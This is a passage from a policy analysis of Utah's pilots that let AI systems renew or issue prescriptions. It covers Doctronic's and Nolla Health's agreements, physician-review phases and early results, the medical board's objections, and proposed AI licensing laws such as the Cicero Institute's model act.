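The more surprising promise is to the doctor named as prescriber, for whom the agreement suspends enforcement of Utah's rules against prescribing without enough information and against knowingly lending out a licence. Read literally, this clause protects a doctor who never looks at a case, but not one who phones the patient to ask about blood thinners. The office says in its public FAQ that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the clause.

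The agreement also relaxes some telehealth rules. For example, Doctronic doesn't have to keep the medical records that a telehealth provider must normally make available to each patient.

Most other duties remain. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. It must log each decision, report to the office every month and obey privacy law. Injured patients can still sue, and state bodies other than the licensing division can still act against the company. The office can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason, by email, whereas disciplining a doctor can take years.

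### Terms of service that disclaim liability

A patient's right to sue offers little protection if she waives it when she opens an account. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) reviewed Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The October 2025 agreement hadn't forbidden such terms. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap.

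A later agreement with another company, Nolla Health, addresses this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla's parent company prohibits user terms that "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla must submit its terms to the office before it launches.

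The FAQ now describes a ban on broad disclaimers as a general condition for participating companies. They must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves. Self-insurance by a young company gives patients little protection, because a mistake that injures many of them could bankrupt the company before they collect anything.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A patient verifies her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or label. The software checks that the name matches and looks up her latest prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries pharmacy records. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether she has side effects, allergies or new medical problems. It must also check her other medicines and supplements for harmful interactions.

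If the software finds the renewal appropriate, it can send the patient's pharmacy a prescription marked as coming from an AI system. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The company began with about 190 drugs for common conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The agreement set out three phases:

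| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement required 250 patients across all drugs before phase two. According to its FAQ, the office has since changed this so that each group of medicines moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only if the office approves. Published accounts differ on whether the 250 reviews are a total or apply to each class of drug.

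The change was sensible, because 250 cases can't reveal much about rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous error once in every 500 renewals, it would have a 61% chance of making none in the first 250. With ten groups of drugs, physicians would review 2,500 renewals before all the groups had advanced, and the chance of seeing no such error would fall below 1%. Physicians could still easily miss an error that affected only one group.

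### What the first reviews found

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. Scaled up to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

| Outcome | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
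| – First physician agreed | about 655 |
| – First physician wanted more information | about 65 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 280 |
| – Physician agreed that this was appropriate | about 193 |
| – Physician thought the AI was too cautious | about 87 |

The additional information physicians wanted included laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those 65 or so cases and usually thought the renewal could go ahead. In 97% of the AI's recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians approved.

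Doctronic also used a published scale to rate how dangerous the disagreements were. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from spring 2026, reports ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and no serious safety incidents. An outside security test found potential weaknesses that could be exploited through deliberate misuse.

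These are decent results for a new system, but the 97% figure is generous. It counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approves it, so adding a second doctor can raise the score but not lower it. In the other 3%, neither doctor was satisfied with the information the AI had gathered. If that rate held in phase three, 300 of every 10,000 renewals would go out even though both doctors would have wanted more information. Many of those would probably be harmless.

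The bigger weakness is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so a gap in the interview could mislead both the doctor and the AI. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the chair of Utah's medical board in June 2026 that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe for independent use. The state has started an independent review of the data, which could help if reviewers contact some patients.

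Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it was too cautious. This would save some patients a wait, but it would remove a doctor from cases where the software's confidence is currently low. The state's office welcomed the caution and wrote that it wasn't in a hurry to reduce it.

Utah has allowed Doctronic to work without a doctor's prior approval in later phases, but hasn't let it reach those phases yet. In November 2026 a licensed practitioner still authorized every request, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026).

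### The medical board's letter and the state's reply

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed. The state's licensing division and AI office refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

| The board's letter | The state's reply |
|---|---|
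| The board learned of the agreement only when the system was already in use | Several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch, and the state will involve the board more in future |
| Each refill needs a clinical reassessment, to adjust doses and check for side effects and interactions | A physician approves every renewal in phase one, and the AI must check for side effects, interactions and allergies |
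| Patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years | A physician must evaluate patients at regular intervals, in person or by telehealth |
| The state let AI or other financial motives override its duty to protect patients | The state has no interest in any company's financial results |
| The state should suspend the programme | Physician review already keeps the pilot at the standard of care |

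The state's point about physician review is a good answer for phase one. But the pilot is meant to reach phase three, when most patients' renewals would go out without a doctor reading them, and the board's main objection applies fully to that phase. Public Citizen (2026), which tracks how often boards discipline doctors, raised a similar objection in May, arguing that renewing a prescription often requires judgment about whether the patient's condition has changed or a laboratory test is overdue.

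The state's reply on consultation is weaker, because officials had more than two months to tell the board between signing the agreement in October 2025 and the service's launch in January. However, the board offered no evidence for its accusation about money.

The board couldn't stop the pilot because it only advises the licensing division. The officials also complained that the members should have made their recommendation in a public meeting. Even so, the criticism led the board and the office to set up a joint working group, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its members, asks for the board's help to evaluate about 40 new proposals.

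### Missing records and riskier drugs

In its May memo, the office considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record. Such a record can show recent blood tests, a new kidney disease or a pregnancy that the patient didn't mention. Pharmacy records mainly show which drugs the patient collected.

The office decided against a strict requirement. Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and if they declined both, it would have to note why. The office argued that many human prescribers also work without full records. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could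 exclude many of the people the pilot might help most.

The memo also explains why this comparison is imperfect. Doctronic's software can't examine the patient, as a doctor in an emergency department can, or remember her, as a local pharmacist may. It also renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, where changes over time matter most.

Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had objected to particular drugs on Doctronic's list, and the memo proposed stricter rules for some of them. Before renewing apixaban, for instance, the software would have to ask about signs of bleeding and whether the patient had recently started a painkiller such as naproxen. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The office has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital,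 a sedative used in headache pills.

If the software followed these rules, it would ask the woman on apixaban and naproxen a question that the invented clinic never asked. Licensed people proposed that protection even though they had no power to stop the service. A board could propose similar protections for any AI clinic if the clinic had to show the board its questions in advance.

### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

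In October 2026 Utah went further and approved Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne. The price starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Vaidya reported that three newly approved pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

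The choice of acne limits the possible harm. Nolla's AI may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must turn away or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The office calls these rules "hard stops".

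Review again decreases in three stages:

1. Two independent Utah physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. Physicians review cases weekly, after the event. Nolla can apply for this stage only once the AI and the physicians have agreed in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no hard stops across hundreds of cases.
3. Physicians review at least 10% of cases each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

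Nolla must report a serious adverse event within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to human review.

These conditions are stricter than Doctronic's original ones, which listed agreement with physicians as a benchmark but set no number. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have missed Nolla's target, although the two tasks are different. Requiring a perfect record on hard stops is also good, but an AI that missed none in 300 cases could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%.

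The price also gives Nolla a strong reason to leave the first stage. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, the $4.99 monthly subscription pays for two minutes of the doctor's time, and two five-minute reviews cost $25, or five months of subscription. Unless reviews are very quick or most subscribers rarely need a prescription, the company will lose money until the state lets it use fewer doctors. The regulators should therefore expect pressure to interpret borderline results favourably.

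### Licensing an AI system to prescribe

A waiver expires, so a company that wants to prescribe permanently needs a change in state law, and probably federal law too. Federal drug law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. Every prescription in Utah's pilots still carries a physician's name.

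The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner under federal law if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill would leave states to decide whom to discipline and who pays when the system harms someone.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework with common standards for when an AI tool is ready to practise, according to TechTarget. He compares it to the standards medicine historically set for doctors, which protected patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners.

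Utah's slides outline how this could work. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would keep enforcing standards afterwards. A residency is the supervised work doctors complete after medical school. The slides list three other long-term models: AI working under a physician's supervision, evidence from structured trials, and oversight of a system from development to retirement.

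AI is easier to examine than a person in one respect, because a regulator could test it on far more cases than a medical student could complete. The examination could include 100,000 cases, with thousands in which the patient takes a blood thinner and doesn't mention it unless asked.

After an AI model passes a licensing examination, the company can replace it overnight, whereas a doctor remains the same person. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors change a tool significantly after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. A licence for an AI system would therefore have to cover a particular version, and the regulator would have to decide which updates require a new test. If every small correction required one, companies might leave known errors in place for months.

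In November 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician. The association's members have an economic interest in that position, as they did in earlier disputes over nurse practitioners. The position also has a principled basis, because a program can't fear losing its career. Suspending a program's licence affects behaviour only through the people who profit from the program, so the law might as well apply to those people directly.

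### The Cicero Institute's model act

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill that would license the company providing the AI service. The August 2026 version creates a new kind of provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". A licensed company could use AI to diagnose and treat patients and to prescribe drugs other than controlled substances. With the highest level of licence, no human would need to supervise individual cases.

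Some of its rules would settle questions that current law leaves open. The company would owe the duties of a healthcare provider to any patient who reasonably relies on the service, and its AI would have to meet the standard of a reasonable human in the same specialty. A court would therefore not have to decide whether the company was a "person" practising medicine, as one may have to in the case against OpenAI in Illinois. The regulator could fine the company or take away its licence.

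Other rules favour the applicant. A new company normally gets a provisional licence for two years, during which the state can limit its patients and require physicians to check its work. The state's licensing director has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the proposal needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. That licence lasts until the director decides, but no longer than 90 days. A clinic with 400,000 visits a year would handle nearly 100,000 in 90 days.

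The limits on provisional licensees also have wide exceptions. With a physician's referral or attestation, a company could treat any consenting patient who lives in an area with a shortage of health professionals, regardless of any cap the state had set on its patient numbers or location. A cap might restrict very little in a state like Utah, where 24 of the 29 counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state.

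An advisory board of nine would have four licensed clinicians, four experts in fields such as AI or healthcare administration, and one member of the public. The director would need six votes for any new rule that materially restricted AI providers or made it harder for them to enter the market. The director would also have to show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy. The institute wants to stop doctors from using regulation against competitors, a reasonable concern after the North Carolina dentists' campaign against teeth whitening. But four members could block a safety rule that the other five supported, and the governor could dismiss any member at will.

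### Insurance, the medical director and the damages cap

The company would need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients. The act's example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. The company would also need a bond of at least $50,000.

The example amounts are far too small for a large AI clinic. In the earlier illustration, software that never asked about blood thinners put six people in hospital over 10,000 visits. Over 400,000 visits that would be 240 people, and $3 million would give each of them $12,500. A regulator would have to use the adjustment for scale to set the minimum many times higher.

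Under the act, the medical director, who oversees safety procedures and quality, wouldn't be automatically liable for the AI's outputs, and her appointment alone wouldn't count as practising medicine on individual patients. Other licensing boards couldn't discipline anyone in a way that restricted lawful participation in the service, although they could still punish a professional's independent misconduct. If the director ignored a report about blood thinners, her medical board could probably act only after an argument about whether her failure was independent of the AI.

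The act also caps non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, at an amount each state would choose. The cap would apply while a company has a provisional licence and substantially complies with the rules, except in cases of gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct. Patients could still recover medical bills and lost wages in full. Retired people and others without earnings would lose the most from the cap, because compensation for pain often makes up much of what they can claim.

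The act waives the corporate practice ban enough to let a company hold the licence and bill for its AI's services. Dr. Reyes's management company would no longer need her to own the practice. It still couldn't control the judgment of human clinicians, but it might employ very few.

A version of the act reached Iowa's legislature in 2026. *House Study Bill 766*, as introduced, includes the 90-day default, the damages cap and the two-thirds vote. Its board would have 11 members and would grant the licences itself. The bill protects the medical director more broadly than the August model does, because it drops the qualifier "per-se" from the provision that her appointment doesn't create professional liability for the AI's outputs. The maximum penalty would be $1,000 per violation per day. A year-long breach that counted as one violation would therefore cost at most $365,000, far less than the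 $20 million that the invented clinic gained by breaking the rules.

### Who would answer for a mistake

| | Utah's agreements | Healthy Technology Act | Cicero act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the licence | A physician, with some rules suspended for the AI service | The AI system, if the state authorizes it | The company |
| Who can be disciplined | The company, by losing its waiver; under Doctronic's agreement, a doctor who only lends her name is protected | State law would decide | The company; the medical director only for her own misconduct |
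| Who pays for harm | The company and possibly the physician, through insurance or their own funds | State law would decide | The company, through insurance and a bond, with a temporary cap on some damages |
| What evidence is required | Agreement with physicians in staged reviews | FDA approval, clearance or authorization | Benchmarks at least equal to human performance for a full licence |
| Who can stop the service | The AI office, at any time and for any reason | The state, by withdrawing its authorization, or the FDA | The licensing director, after a process that the company can challenge in court |

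Utah has the quickest way to stop a service, and the Cicero act has the clearest rule on who owes a duty to the patient. Under both, a human could still be named on the paperwork but face less of the personal risk that makes a licensee careful.

### The case for a company licence

The strongest argument for licensing the company is that it controls the software. If a regulator suspends the company's licence, every copy of the AI in that state stops treating patients the same day. When a board suspends a doctor instead, the clinic hires another one and the AI keeps making the same mistake.

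A company can start again more easily than a doctor, though, as the founder of the telehealth company Done did when pharmacies blocked her first practice. The Cicero act requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns at least 10% of a company, but an executive whose last AI clinic lost its licence may have no criminal record. A state could close this gap by barring people who ran a clinic that lost its licence from running another for several years.

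The Cicero Institute's summary of *The AI Clinical Services Act* also argues that people will use medical AI anyway. It describes a market full of consumer apps with no oversight and proposes bringing them into a system with insurance and inspections. The argument is persuasive in the case of the epilepsy patient's family, who have to sue a chatbot company under laws not written for chatbots.

But the act would not cover many of those apps. It exempts AI that only makes suggestions about preventive care or non-critical chronic conditions, even when the suggestions go directly to patients. A chatbot that advised someone with stable high blood pressure to halve her dose might therefore need no licence. The act also requires companies to keep a record of every version of their system for two years, but excludes parts they can't access, such as another company's language model. A clinic built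 on a rented model would therefore not have to keep a record of that model, even though it could be the part that caused an error.

A state could also bring AI into the system without capping damages or granting licences by default. The institute defends these measures as ways to attract investment, and some companies might stay away without them. But a state could start with the duties and insurance and add incentives later if too few companies applied.

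### The case for keeping a human licensee

Defenders of the current rule can point out that a prescription renewal is one of the few reasons a doctor has to see a patient whose condition seems stable. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. A man who needs a new prescription for his blood pressure might mention chest pain during the visit. If an AI renews the drug in five minutes, he is saved the trip, but his doctor may not hear about the pain.

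The reply is that many renewals never involved such a visit. Software that asks eight sets of questions could be an improvement on a nurse clicking through a queue on a doctor's behalf. Some patients also stop taking their pills when a prescription runs out. The Utah office's memo cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A co-founder of Doctronic, quoted in Fierce Healthcare, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription, including cost, so faster renewals could prevent only part of the problem.

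Utah's pilot could help settle the disagreement if it measured how many patients kept taking their drugs and how many ended up in hospital, and compared both figures with those for similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. So far the state has data on how often doctors agree with the AI, but no robust evidence on benefits. With a few hundred patients, even a good comparison would miss rare outcomes.

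A state can also require both kinds of licence. The English regulator authorized Garfield.Law as a firm and still holds named solicitors responsible for the work of the firm's AI. A state could license an AI clinic and require it to have a physician with the authority to switch the system off. She would answer to her medical board if she saw the reports about blood thinners and left the system running. Holding her responsible for every error in 400,000 visits would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.
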